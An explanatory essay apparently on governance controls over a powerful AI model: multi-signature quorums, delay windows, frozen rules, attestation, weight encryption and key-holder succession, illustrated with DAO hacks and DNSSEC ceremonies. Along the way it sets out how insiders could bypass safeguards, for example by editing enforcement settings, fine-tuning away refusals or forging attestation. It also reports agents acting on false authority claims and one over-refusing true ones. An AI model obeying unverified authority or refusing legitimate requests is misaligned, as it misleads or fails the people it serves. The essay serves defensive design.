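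Microsoft treats deletion and permanent destruction as separate operations with separate permissions. It says that giving those permissions to different people "effectively requires quorum". Customers can also turn on a protection that stops anyone, including Microsoft, from shortening the window between deletion and permanent destruction.

These measures do not cover copies outside the service. Users can download the public half of some AWS keys and use it outside AWS. After the key is deleted, they can still encrypt data with the public half. They get no warning that nobody will be able to decrypt the result, and the alarm cannot detect this use. Similarly, a reversal inside the company has no effect on leaked weights.

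Blockchain projects call their waiting periods timelocks. After a vote, the approved change sits in a queue before the software carries it out. Feichtinger and colleagues list timelocks for 26 DAOs as of 31 March 2024. The value for three large ones, Compound, Uniswap and ENS, is 172,800, which the paper labels as blocks but is evidently seconds, or exactly two days. Nine others have the same delay, Braintrust waits seven days, and one project has no delay. On the assumptions above, two days would be long enough to catch 78 per cent of bad orders, and a month would be long enough to catch nearly all. Deleting an old key is rarely urgent, whereas a project that manages other people's money may need to react to a market within days.

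### The day that Beanstalk did not use

Beanstalk was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited assets could vote on changes to the program, and an approved proposal could make the program run new code. In April 2022, a thief used this procedure to empty Beanstalk, after a 24-hour delay during which anyone could have looked at the proposal.

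gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, written for the security company Immunefi, compares Beanstalk's two ways of carrying out a proposal. On the ordinary route, voting closed first, so votes acquired later were useless. The emergency route was for urgent repairs. It needed two-thirds of the votes and a proposal at least a day old, but voting stayed open until the very moment the program acted.

On 16 April, the thief submitted two proposals. BIP-18 would hand Beanstalk's funds to the thief, and BIP-19 offered $250,000 to Ukraine. BIP-18's purpose was hard to see. Cyfrin, which trains blockchain security researchers, describes it as unusually empty and says the thief deployed the malicious contract only after submitting both proposals. BIP-19's donation code was named "initBip18", so a reader could easily have taken the two proposals for parts of one gift. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized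 Governance in DeFi* (2023) likewise describes a harmless-looking donation that hid the real function behind a mechanism for calling code stored elsewhere.

According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the developers said afterwards that they had noticed something "very strange" but had not realised an attack was in progress.

The next day, at about 12:24 UTC according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the thief took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. The thief turned the money into deposits that carried votes, which gave them about 80 per cent of the voting power, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). They then triggered the emergency route, took the funds and repaid the loans, all in one transaction.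 Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the software followed its rules exactly.

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the thief's profit at about $76 million. The developers could not reverse the transfer and had to ask for the money back. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reported that the developers offered the thief a bounty for returning 90 per cent of it. Beanstalk then gave up token voting and, as gmhacker.eth notes, gave control to a wallet with several key holders.

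The delay failed partly because it began when BIP-18 was proposed instead of when it was approved. For a whole day the proposal was far short of the votes it needed, and once it had them there was no time left to object. The company head could exploit the same flaw by submitting his order, leaving it unsigned until everyone had forgotten it, and collecting three signatures minutes before it took effect. The AI company's delay should start only when the third signature is recorded in the log. The order should also include the hash of every file it will use, so that nobody can supply the dangerous part later.

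Starting the clock at the right moment would not have helped Beanstalk's developers understand what BIP-18 did. Detection means recognising that an order is bad, which takes longer than seeing it and sometimes never happens. If one bad order in five looks innocent to everybody, no window can catch more than 80 per cent of bad orders. A 72-hour window would catch 92 per cent of the recognisable ones, or 73 per cent of the total.

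### Who may cancel

Suppose three corrupt key holders approve removing the safeguards. If cancelling also takes three, the two honest holders cannot stop the removal before the delay ends. A cancellation rule that strict helps when a signer realises they made a mistake, but not when the signers are conspiring.

If any key holder can cancel an order alone, one corrupt holder can block every order. If each of five holders has a 0.1 probability of being corrupt, as in the earlier comparison of m-of-n rules, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 0.41. Requiring two holders to cancel lowers the chance that corrupt holders can block orders to 0.081, and still lets two honest holders stop three corrupt ones.

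Suppose each honest key holder has a 92 per cent chance of recognising the bad order and objecting in time, independently of the others. Both will do so 84 per cent of the time. Exactly three key holders are corrupt with probability 0.0081, and four or more with probability 0.00046, in which case too few honest people remain. The chance that a bad order goes through is therefore

0.00046 + 0.0081 × 0.16 = 0.0018

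This is about a fifth of the 0.0086 for a 3-of-5 rule with no window. Requiring four signatures would lower the figure further, to 0.00046, but two missing key holders could then prevent any approval. With a right to cancel, an absent person does not block approval, because only an active objection counts.

Some DAOs give a guardian, either one account or a group with a shared wallet, the right to cancel proposals. Feichtinger and colleagues note that a guardian can stop malicious proposals, but an untrustworthy one can cancel every decision it dislikes. The head of the AI company should not be the guardian, because if three key holders ordered his access narrowed, he could cancel the order each time they issued it.

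Two key holders could also obstruct their colleagues this way for months. That is tolerable when the order would remove safeguards, because the system stays as it is, but harmful when the two are protecting a faulty control. The company could allow a cancelled order to return if four key holders sign it, since the one remaining opponent cannot cancel it alone. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest making vetoes expensive, though they have not tested this. A fee would probably discourage an honest academic serving as a key holder more than a rich company head.

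The company head could also abuse the process by resubmitting a cancelled order every week until one of the two objectors was unavailable. A cancelled order should therefore stay blocked for, say, 30 days unless four people sign it. A key holder who is worried but has not found a second objector could be allowed to extend the reversal window once, by 48 hours. On the earlier assumptions, this extension raises the share of bad orders caught from 92 to 99 per cent.

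Giving everyone the right to cancel a proposal doesn't help if nobody uses it. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attacker who, in November 2023, bought voting tokens in Indexed Finance, a project that had lost most of its following, and proposed taking control of its remaining assets. The attacker sold the tokens before voting ended, which under the project's rules allowed anyone to cancel the proposal. Nobody did, and voters only narrowly defeated it.

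### Fixes that cannot wait

A delay on every change would also delay repairs to known faults. If users discover a phrase that gets around the safeguards, everyone who reads a 72-hour notice of the repair would learn of the weakness while the system was still exposed. Feichtinger and colleagues also count slow decisions as a risk for DAOs. The company in the example can easily halt the system as a first response, since any one key holder can do it.

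If halting the system would be dangerous, the repair should take effect at once and stay reversible for 72 hours. It should not become permanent just because nobody objects, since people approve urgent repairs in a hurry. The rules could require three key holders to review and confirm it. If they don't, the system should switch to its simpler backup service, because restoring the old version would bring back the flaw.

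The enforcement point has to identify urgent repairs without relying on how an order is described. It could limit them to orders that add a filter, narrow permissions or return to a version that key holders have already approved. New weights would not qualify, because a hash cannot show whether retraining fixed a weakness or planted one. Beanstalk's emergency route had no such limit and would run any code that received enough votes. The company head's order removes safeguards and stops the logging, so the enforcement point would delay it for the full 72 hours even if all five key holders had signed it as an emergency.

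## Parts that no one may change, and the machine that enforces the rules

If the company head can edit the rules, he can bypass the key holders and the 72-hour wait. Suppose the enforcement point reads the required number of signatures from a settings file that his engineers maintain. If an engineer changes that number from 3 to 1, the company head can order the safeguards removed with only his own signature. The engineer could also set the delay to zero or send the log to a disk that nobody reads.

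The company head could also leave the rules alone and change the machine that enforces them. If he controls the hardware that runs the enforcement point, his staff can install a version that accepts anything he signs. They could also move the model to a computer that has no enforcement point. Limiting his authority therefore requires a few rules that nobody can edit and a model that runs only on machines that apply them.

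### The smallest set of fixed rules

The company should make as few parts unchangeable as possible, because any of them may contain a mistake that nobody could then repair. But it needs to protect at least four rules from change.

| Rule | What the company head could do if he could change it |
|---|---|
| A set number of key holders must agree | Lower the number to one and sign alone |
| The enforcement point logs every order before acting on it | Use the model without leaving evidence |
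| Every key holder receives notice of every dangerous order | Let the delay run out before anyone objects |
| Changes to these rules take effect only after a delay | Change the other three overnight |

The delay must also apply to changes in its own length. Suppose rule changes wait 30 days, but the length of the delay can be changed without waiting. Three corrupt key holders could cut it to one minute on Monday and lower the number of required signatures on Tuesday. If shortening the delay also takes 30 days, the two honest key holders have a month to stop them.

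The company should freeze the requirement to keep a log, but not the logging program. The enforcement point can accept the required proof of a log entry from any program that produces it correctly. Engineers can then replace a faulty logging program, but they cannot run the system without one. The enforcement point needs no command to turn logging off. The model, its instructions and its safeguards need regular changes, so they don't belong in the frozen part.

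### Fixing the software on the machine

A computer starts by running a small program, called boot code, stored on one of its chips. If the manufacturer puts this code in read-only memory, no later software can alter it. The boot code uses a built-in public key to check the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the enforcement point starts. If an engineer edits the enforcement point to accept a single signature, the check fails and the machine does not run it.

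Someone with the private signing key could sign the edited version, so the company should split that key among the key holders too. The boot code should also reject older versions, which still have valid signatures. A weakness in the boot code is permanent. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the boot code of every iPhone model from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold.

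A key holder in another city can use remote attestation to check what the machine is running. A security chip in the machine records the hash of each program as it starts. When her device sends the machine a new random number, the chip signs the hashes and the number with a key that the manufacturer installed. Her device then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, the company cannot replay an old answer.

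The company head's staff could still run altered software on one machine and pass her question to an unaltered machine next to it. To prevent this, the unaltered machine's chip can also sign a public key whose private half never leaves the approved program. If she encrypts everything she sends with that public key, the altered machine cannot read it. Attestation still covers only the machine that answered, and there may be ten others in the building.

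### Fixing the weights and the records

The enforcement point can store the hash of the approved weights and compare it with the hash of the weights file each time the model starts. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes more than eight minutes, and an engineer could swap the file after the check. The machine should therefore hash the weights as it copies them into protected memory, and run the model only from there. The key holders should keep their own copies of the approved hash so that nobody can replace the stored one unnoticed.

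An engineer could change the system's behaviour without altering the weights, by changing the written instructions, removing a filter that screens the answers, or loading a small file of adjustments alongside the weights. The hash therefore has to cover the instructions, the filters and any adjustment files as well as the weights.

Write-once storage can protect the hashes and old log entries. In the compliance mode of AWS's storage service, not even the account's root user can delete or overwrite a locked file before a set date, or shorten the period. Impossible Cloud, another storage company, has a similar mode, and its help page *How to delete objects or buckets protected by Object Lock* explains that deleting the entire storage account gets around the lock. The company head should therefore not own the account. The lock also cannot ensure that entries are written in the first place.

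A blockchain can store a program, called a smart contract, that nobody can change. Such a contract could hold the list of key holders, count their signatures and enforce the delay. But some contracts only look fixed. Mondaq's *Smart contracts ruling forces a blockchain development rethink* explains that developers often put a proxy contract in front, which passes each request to another contract. They upgrade the system by directing the proxy to a new contract, so the key holders would have to check for a proxy. Even a fixed contract can't control a data centre. It can record that three people approved an order, but a machine must read the record and act on it, and the company head may own that machine.

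### Encrypting the weights

In the earlier example, an engineer carried a backup disk out of the building and the log didn't record it. If the company encrypts the weights under a split key, no one can decrypt the weights on that disk without three shares of the key. The key holders' devices send their shares only to a machine that has passed remote attestation. The machine rebuilds the key in protected memory, loads the weights and erases the key. Every restart then requires three key holders, which the company already wanted.

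The weights have to be readable in memory while the model runs, so anyone who can read that memory can copy them. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an online forum, would avoid this by training and running the model under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The proposal would require m of n key shares to send the model a question or read its answer. If the model misbehaved, the key holders would permanently cut it off by destroying enough shares, which means three in a 3-of-5 group.

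The proposer acknowledges that the scheme would require an extremely large amount of computation and that the key holders would become a bottleneck. One commenter replied that a shutdown switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly as much, and that somebody could still threaten the key holders or persuade a colleague to run an unencrypted copy. The proposer answered that encryption makes stolen weights useless, which a switch cannot do. They were discussing an AI that tries to escape, but protection against theft matters more when a company head wants a private copy. For now, ordinary encryption with protected memory is the practical version.

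### Hardware, copies and new models

The company head's staff can also open the machine and replace the chip that holds the boot code, or attach equipment to the memory. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by placing inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory. With such a key, the staff could run altered software and forge the report that the key holders receive. Tamper-resistant cases make these attacks harder. A better precaution is to keep the machine in a building that another company runs, and require people from two organisations to be present when anyone opens the cabinet. Physical controls can keep the company head from using the model, but he could still shut it down by not paying the electricity bill.

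Someone who can find another copy of the model doesn't need to attack the machine. The people who trained the model worked with unencrypted weights, and copies may remain on training servers and in old backups. Encrypting the weights now doesn't protect those copies, so encryption has to begin with training.

He could also have a different model trained without safeguards, which the first model's enforcement point would not control. Training a strong model from scratch takes so many processors that the operators of an outside data centre would probably notice, but adapting weights that another company has published takes far fewer.

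### Why a trained refusal is not a fixed part

It might seem simpler to train the model itself to refuse the company head unless two colleagues agree. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

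The formula works for any desired output, so engineers can train refusals with examples of refusals and remove them with examples of obedience. The weights that produce a refusal aren't marked, and nothing in the formula protects the results of earlier training. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can therefore remove a trained refusal. Hashes and encryption can protect the refusal by preventing fine-tuning, but the training itself does not protect it.

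A model with fixed weights may still judge authority badly. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments on this. In a typical task, an AI agent reads a message claiming that somebody has approved a $100 expense. The agent can request payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing. A separate payment tool acts only on a valid proof, meaning recent signatures from enough different people on that exact payment. Each task had a version where the claim was true and one where it was false, and the two looked identical to the agent.

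Building a false proof required enough corrupt signers to supply the required number of signatures. When the agent was Llama 4 Maverick, the tool carried out all of the false claims if there were enough corrupt signers and none if there were too few. This confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence about models in general, because Llama was the only model that passed the selection checks, which required, among other things, that a model behave as the researchers expected.

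The signature rule did not make the models themselves careful. In a separate test, in which the agents chose an action but no tool carried it out, Llama acted on 59 of 60 unsigned false claims (98.3 per cent), Nemotron 3 Super on half and Claude Sonnet 5 on none. Adding a label that conferred no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3 per cent, while naming a verified sender lowered it to zero for both true and false claims. Caution could be just as unhelpful, as when Claude acted on only 0.8 per cent of true claims in another test with a 2-of-3 rule.

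When Zhu and colleagues gave the agents invalid proofs, Llama still requested the action in 54.2 per cent of cases and Nemotron in 52.1 per cent. The tool carried out none of these requests. This result was certain in advance because the researchers had programmed the tool to reject invalid proofs from any model.

These tasks were artificial, and the guarantee depends on a trustworthy checking program that nobody can bypass. If enough signers are corrupt, they can still approve a lie. But the results support checking the company head's order outside the model, in a program where approval depends only on the number of signatures and arguments have no effect. The model can also be trained to refuse as an extra precaution, but the system should not rely on that training.

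### What Tornado Cash's fixed pools protected

Tornado Cash is a set of contracts on Ethereum that pools many people's deposits so outsiders cannot easily trace who withdrew which money. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court opinion (Willett, 2024), describes how the developers gave up control in 2020. In a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanently unchangeable. Holders of a voting token could still change other parts.

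In May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash's voting with a proposal that resembled one voters had approved before but contained an extra function. After it passed, the attacker used that function to replace part of the code and create 1.2 million votes for themselves, more than the roughly 700,000 legitimate votes. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* noted that the code that ran was not what people had voted for.

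According to Unchained (2023), the attacker could not drain the pools directly, but took 483,000 voting tokens and sold most of them for $680,000. Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023) put the loss from the voting system at more than $1 million. The parts around the pools were less safe. Unchained warned that the attacker could alter the router, which passes money to and from the pools, and divert deposits and withdrawals. Nova, a smaller version that voters could upgrade, held about 500 ether, worth some $900,000. Its users had only a seven-day delay to withdraw their money.

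The legitimate voters got control back because the attacker returned it. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reported that the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. One member told the others that they had no choice.

The next attack, like the one at Bybit, exploited the interface that people used rather than the pools themselves. Cimpanu (2024), in *Backdoor code found in Tornado Cash*, reported that a developer had added code to the user interface that sent copies of depositors' withdrawal notes to an outside server. A note works like a private key, so the pools, working as designed, would have paid the deposit to whoever had it. Protos' *Tornado Cash funds ‘at risk’ after hacker injects malicious code* traced the code to a proposal that voters had received two months earlier.

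Permanence also protected people whom the authorities wanted to stop. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. The Fifth Circuit observed that the contracts kept running despite the sanctions and that the hackers could still retrieve their assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). The AI company can avoid this problem by never freezing any part that would prevent the system from being halted.

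### The wallets that nobody could open

Parity Technologies made Ethereum wallets that needed several signatures to move money. After thieves took more than $30 million from them in July 2017, the company released a new version. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017) explains that each new wallet was a small contract that depended on one shared library contract for its main functions. Owners could not connect a wallet to a different library.

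Parity had adapted the library from an ordinary wallet and left in the commands for claiming ownership and self-destruction. Nobody had claimed the library. A programmer recommended a fix in August, but the company took this for a "convenience enhancement" and postponed it, according to Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017). On 6 November, a user called devops199 claimed the library and destroyed it. He said it was an accident, but one customer called it deliberate.

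This blocked 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, worth about $170 million that week. Nobody had stolen the money, and the owners could still sign with their keys, but the program that acted on their signatures was gone.

Only a hard fork, a change to Ethereum itself, could bring the library back. The network's users had made such a change in 2016 to reverse a large theft, and those who objected split off and kept a separate blockchain. In December 2017, Parity proposed letting the creators of destroyed contracts put new code at the old addresses. Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017) pointed out that this would let the creator of any contract with a self-destruct function revive it with different code, so people could no longer rely on a destroyed contract being gone permanently.

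The money is still out of reach. Richardson (2025), in *$3,430,000,000 in Ethereum (ETH) ‘Lost Forever’ Due to This Reason*, reported a count of lost ether by Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The count included 306,276 ether lost by the Web3 Foundation, one victim of the Parity fault. That ether was worth about $1.15 billion at the price in the report.

Parity had made the link between each wallet and the library permanent, but someone could still destroy the library. The AI company would repeat this mistake if its frozen enforcement point relied on a signature-checking service on another machine. Anyone who deleted that service could lock out all five key holders.

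### Clauses closed to amendment

Some constitutions contain clauses that no majority may amend. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states this way. Its drafters had reason to distrust large majorities, because the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had passed with the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

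The same method can protect a bad rule. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and also barred any amendment lifting that restriction sooner. But the protection had an end date, and Congress banned the imports from the first day it could.

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and prohibited amending that limit. The country's Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. No one had to amend the clause, because the court no longer applied it. An AI system's enforcement point has the same role as the court, so making a rule's text unchangeable achieves little if the company head can replace the program that applies it.

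A machine that enforces rules exactly as written could also be a danger, because it will apply a foolish rule for as long as it runs. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do any human task would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Institutions today rely on human staff, who often have goals of their own. With AI staff, badly chosen and inflexible goals might persist indefinitely, although the same stability could preserve liberal democracy. The paper's argument is about what would be feasible, not what is likely, and a company's rule about signatures is a much smaller matter.

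*AGI and Lock-in* also describes institutions where only certain people's decisions can change the institution's values. A company could treat its most important rules the same way.

### Slow amendment by a larger quorum

The company could require four of five key holders to sign any amendment to the protected rules, with the change taking effect 30 days after the fourth signature. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least four holders are corrupt is 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,200. If one honest holder remained, that person could not cancel the change alone but would have a month to go to the board, a court or the press.

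The company can reduce the risk that unreachable key holders block an amendment by giving people a month to sign. Suppose each of the five key holders has a 2 per cent chance of being unreachable for the whole month. The chance that at least two are unreachable, enough to block the amendment, is then 0.38 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would raise the chance of a block to 9.6 per cent and let any one person prevent a repair.

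Some minimums could be fixed so that even all five key holders together can't change them. The key holders might be able to change the number of signatures required, but never to fewer than three, and the delay, but never to less than a week. There are few honest reasons to go lower, so freezing these minimums would cause few problems. Freezing the exact numbers would cause more, for instance if the company later wanted nine key holders.

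The company also needs a way to recover if the frozen part turns out to be faulty, which Parity's customers lacked. It could allow the key holders to move the weights to a new machine with a new enforcement point. The move should require the same four signatures and 30 days as an amendment, since the new machine could have any rules. Allowing such moves weakens the frozen minimums, because four key holders could use one to escape them. If the company forbids these moves, no one can escape the minimums, but the company could lose the model if the enforcement point is faulty.

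## Replacing key holders and keys

A company head who cannot persuade three key holders to remove the safeguards can wait for them to leave. Key holders die, resign and lose their keys, and the company will eventually replace all five. If the company head chooses the successors, he controls a quorum after three vacancies without breaking any rule.

The wait may be short. If each of the five key holders stays five years on average and is equally likely to leave at any time, the first leaves after about 12 months, the second 15 months later and the third 20 months after that. Three departures therefore take a little under four years. If he holds one of the keys himself, he needs only two of the other four to leave, which takes just under three years. He can speed this up by offering an uncooperative key holder a better job abroad.

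Despite the danger, the company has to replace key holders, because otherwise the group would eventually be too small to act. It also has to deal with capture, where a key holder starts acting for somebody else, perhaps because the company now employs her husband. But anyone who can remove a captured key holder can also remove an honest one.

### New shares for the same key

A key holder who leaves may keep a copy of her share. The other key holders can make that copy useless without changing the key, by a method that Amir Herzberg and three colleagues published in 1995 under the name proactive secret sharing. (One of the four was Moti Yung, who later lost his own key in the IACR's election.)

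In the earlier example, the polynomial 11 + 3x + 5x² modulo 17 hid the key 11 and gave the shares 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. To reshare, the group adds a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, such as 2x + 4x². Its values for the five key holders are 6, 3, 8, 4 and 8, so the new shares are 8, 6, 5, 5 and 6. The value at x = 0 has not moved, and key holders 1, 2 and 3 can still recover it with their usual weights:

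3·8 − 3·6 + 5 = 11

Now the fifth key holder leaves with her old share, 15, and persuades key holders 1 and 2 to help her with their new ones. The weights for these three people are 11, 4 and 3 modulo 17, which gives

11·8 + 4·6 + 3·15 = 157

This leaves 4 when divided by 17, which is not the key. Her new share, 6, would have given 11.

Nobody needs to know the polynomial that the group adds. Each key holder picks a polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, sends each colleague one value of it, and adds up the values she receives. A dishonest key holder could try to change the key by picking a polynomial that does not equal zero there. Feldman's check exposes this because each key holder must publish 64 raised to her constant term, which is 64⁰, or 1, if the term is zero.

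The successor needs a share too, and she can't update the old one if her predecessor took it to the grave. Any three remaining key holders can compute it for her. To find the value at x = 5 from the new shares of key holders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −8 and 6:

3·8 − 8·6 + 6·5 = 6

The three mask their separate parts with random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the successor learns only her own share. The same calculation replaces a lost share.

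Resharing is worth doing even when nobody leaves. If a thief has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of copying any given share, he has an 11 per cent chance of copying at least three of the five within five years. If the group reshares every month, he has to copy three in the same month, and his chance over the five years drops to about 1 in 13,000.

### Why old shares stay dangerous

All of this assumes that the key holders delete their old shares, which nobody can verify. Three people who kept 2, 3 and 14 can still compute 11, which is still the key. The departed fifth key holder can therefore recover it without any new shares if two colleagues saved their old ones, and those colleagues may well be current key holders whom everybody trusts.

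Only a new key shuts out people who still hold old shares. The group generates the new key, and three key holders use the old one to sign an order naming the new public key. The enforcement point then stops accepting the old key, so the old shares no longer authorise anything. Like any other change to the rules, this order must be sent to every key holder and go through a waiting period before it takes effect. Otherwise, conspirators with three old shares could sign an order themselves and install their own key.

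Revoking a key has no effect on a machine that never receives the revocation. If the company head's staff restore an enforcement point from last year's backup, it will accept last year's key unless its boot code rejects older versions. A new key also doesn't protect encrypted weights that somebody has already copied. Anyone with an old backup disk and three old key shares can decrypt the weights on it for as long as the disk lasts, so the company should encrypt the weights again under the new key and destroy every old copy it can find.

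Replacement is much simpler when the enforcement point counts separate signatures. It deletes one public key from its list and adds another, and from that moment the former key holder's private key can no longer be used to sign valid orders. The company would then need to reshare only the key that encrypts the weights.

### Who chooses the successor

One reason to let the root holder appoint key holders is that he is probably the best judge of who understands the system. But this would give him control of the quorum on the timetable above, and a key holder who is grateful for the appointment may readily agree to his requests.

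The remaining key holders could choose each replacement instead. This lets an honest group choose honest successors, but it also lets three corrupt members fill every vacancy with an ally. Even honest people tend to pick colleagues they know, so a group of five that began with different employers and advisers may all come from one circle of friends after ten years of replacements.

If a different outside body fills each seat, for example a university, an audit firm and a professional society, the company head has to influence three organisations instead of one. This is harder, provided they don't depend on the company for money. However, these bodies have little reason to fill a seat quickly or choose carefully. The rules must also set out in advance what happens when one of them closes, because whoever names its replacement controls the seat.

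Drawing lots prevents anyone from promising a seat to a friend, but people can still influence the result by choosing who is on the list of candidates. If one in five people on a long list is an ally of the company head, allies have a 5.8 per cent chance of winning at least three of the five seats. If half are allies, the chance is 50 per cent. To deal with this problem, Venice from 1268 elected its doge through many alternating rounds of lots and votes, so that no family could foresee who would sit on the last panel. A company could use a simpler process, but it should at least take its random numbers from a source it does not run, such as a public lottery draw named in advance.

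Fixed terms set the date each seat falls vacant, regardless of who appoints the next key holder. They also limit how long a captured key holder can serve, without anyone having to accuse her of anything. If five key holders serve staggered five-year terms, one seat changes each year, so a dishonest appointer needs more than two years to place three people, and everyone else can see it happening. He could place all three in one day if the five terms ended together. The terms should not be renewable, because a key holder who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

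A combination of methods seems best for the AI company. Outside bodies would nominate people for staggered terms. Three sitting key holders would sign each change after checking the nominee's identity and independence, and the change would take effect 30 days later. The company head would have no vote. Removing a key holder before her term ends should require the agreement of all four of her colleagues, so that three corrupt key holders cannot expel an honest one. The drawback is that two corrupt key holders could protect each other until their terms run out.

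### Empty seats and silent key holders

If three seats are empty, the remaining key holders cannot approve replacements. How often this happens depends mainly on how fast the company fills vacancies. If key holders serve five years on average and each replacement takes a year, at least three seats will be empty about 3.5 per cent of the time. If each replacement takes three months, that falls to 0.1 per cent.

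Some groups let the number of people required to act shrink with the membership, so that a majority of whoever remains is enough. For an AI system this would be a bad mistake, because the company head could empty seats until one friendly key holder was a majority. The number required should stay at three however few key holders are left.

Sealed backups are a better remedy, but they make misuse more likely. If the company leaves two extra shares in sealed envelopes with a bank and a notary, anyone who can get the envelopes opened needs three of seven shares instead of three of five. If each share has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, the probability of misuse rises from 0.0086 to 0.026. A separate recovery key avoids this increase. If the recovery key is split among seven other people and five of them are needed to use it, its probability of misuse is 0.00018. The enforcement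 point can also refuse to accept it for anything except installing new key holders after a delay.

Often nobody will know whether a key holder has died or just stopped reading her messages. The monthly test signature suggested earlier gives a warning, and the rules could pass her seat automatically to a named deputy once she has missed enough tests. If healthy key holders forget one test in 20, the five of them will miss about 15 tests in five years, so a rule that acted on one missed test would wrongly replace about three people a year. Over the same five years, a holder would miss two tests in a row about 0.7 times and three in a row about 0.04 times. False alarms would be more common than this, because someone in hospital or at sea misses several tests together.

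If the company head's staff run the mail server that delivers the tests, they could also block the tests and make three key holders appear to have died in the same quarter. The enforcement point should therefore send the tests directly to the key holders' devices, and a missed deadline should start a 30-day notice period that the key holder can end with a single signature. The enforcement point should transfer only one seat at a time. It can store each deputy's public key in advance, inactive, so that nobody has to find a dead key holder's share.

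A founder planning for his own death may prefer to leave everything to one trusted heir. That heir would be a new root holder.

### The internet's root key

One organisation has been replacing key holders and keys in public since 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension, DNSSEC, signs the answers so that a forged address fails a check. The signatures form a chain that starts from a single root key signing key. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the key's public half and accept it without further proof, so anyone who misused the private half could make false addresses look genuine.

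The key's operator is IANA, part of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key to stay inside hardware security modules and requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. None of the officers may be affiliated with IANA, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS.

Each officer takes home a physical key to a safe deposit box in IANA's facility, not a share of the cryptographic key. The box holds a smartcard that the module requires. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so security does not depend on keeping the PIN secret. When an officer leaves, she hands over the physical key. She may have had it copied, but she would still have to get into the safe room to use the copy.

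Seven other outsiders, the recovery key share holders, guard against the loss of the modules. Each holds a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and five shares are enough to rebuild it. The holders keep their smartcards themselves, in tamper-evident bags in widely separated places, and each must prove once a year that they still have theirs. IANA's recovery procedure starts when two shares are gone, so the group replaces them while the remaining five can still rebuild the key.

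According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), reaching and activating a module takes at least seven people: the three officers, a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and two people who open the safes. IANA designed these combinations so that if 5 per cent of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to collude would be below one in a million.

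The officers provide only part of that protection. The chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is 0.0038, or about 1 in 266, and the rest of the protection comes from the other four people. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. If those four worked for one employer and its head gave the dishonest order, the relevant chance would be the officers' 1 in 266. The same would be true if an AI company added four of its own staff to the ceremony.

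Officers and key-share holders serve limited terms. IANA repeats background checks on people in trusted roles at least every five years, including checks on their finances where the law allows. IANA's own security staff keep the list of officers and arrange the handovers, so the outsiders' independence depends partly on the organisation they check, and publicity has to make up for this.

An outsider who swapped one officer for another would have to do it in public. For a ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the machines' logs, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and certificates for the destruction of two old modules. IANA (2026) also reported that the root key operation had passed its sixteenth audit in a row without exceptions.

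### Changing a key that everyone already trusts

The first root key served for eight years because, as Huston (2026) explains in *Rolling the Root Key*, there is no key above it to confirm a new one and no convenient way to get a new one quickly into every resolver. IANA signs the new key with the old one. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure trusts the new key only after seeing it, validly signed, for at least 30 days. This wait is a reversal window for the key change. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that someone with a bogus key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers accepted it.

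The first change of the root key was due in October 2017. Shortly before, resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and the reports made little sense. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers reported trusting keys that nobody had ever used for the root, while others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not updated. It changed the key on 11 October 2018, with few disruptions.

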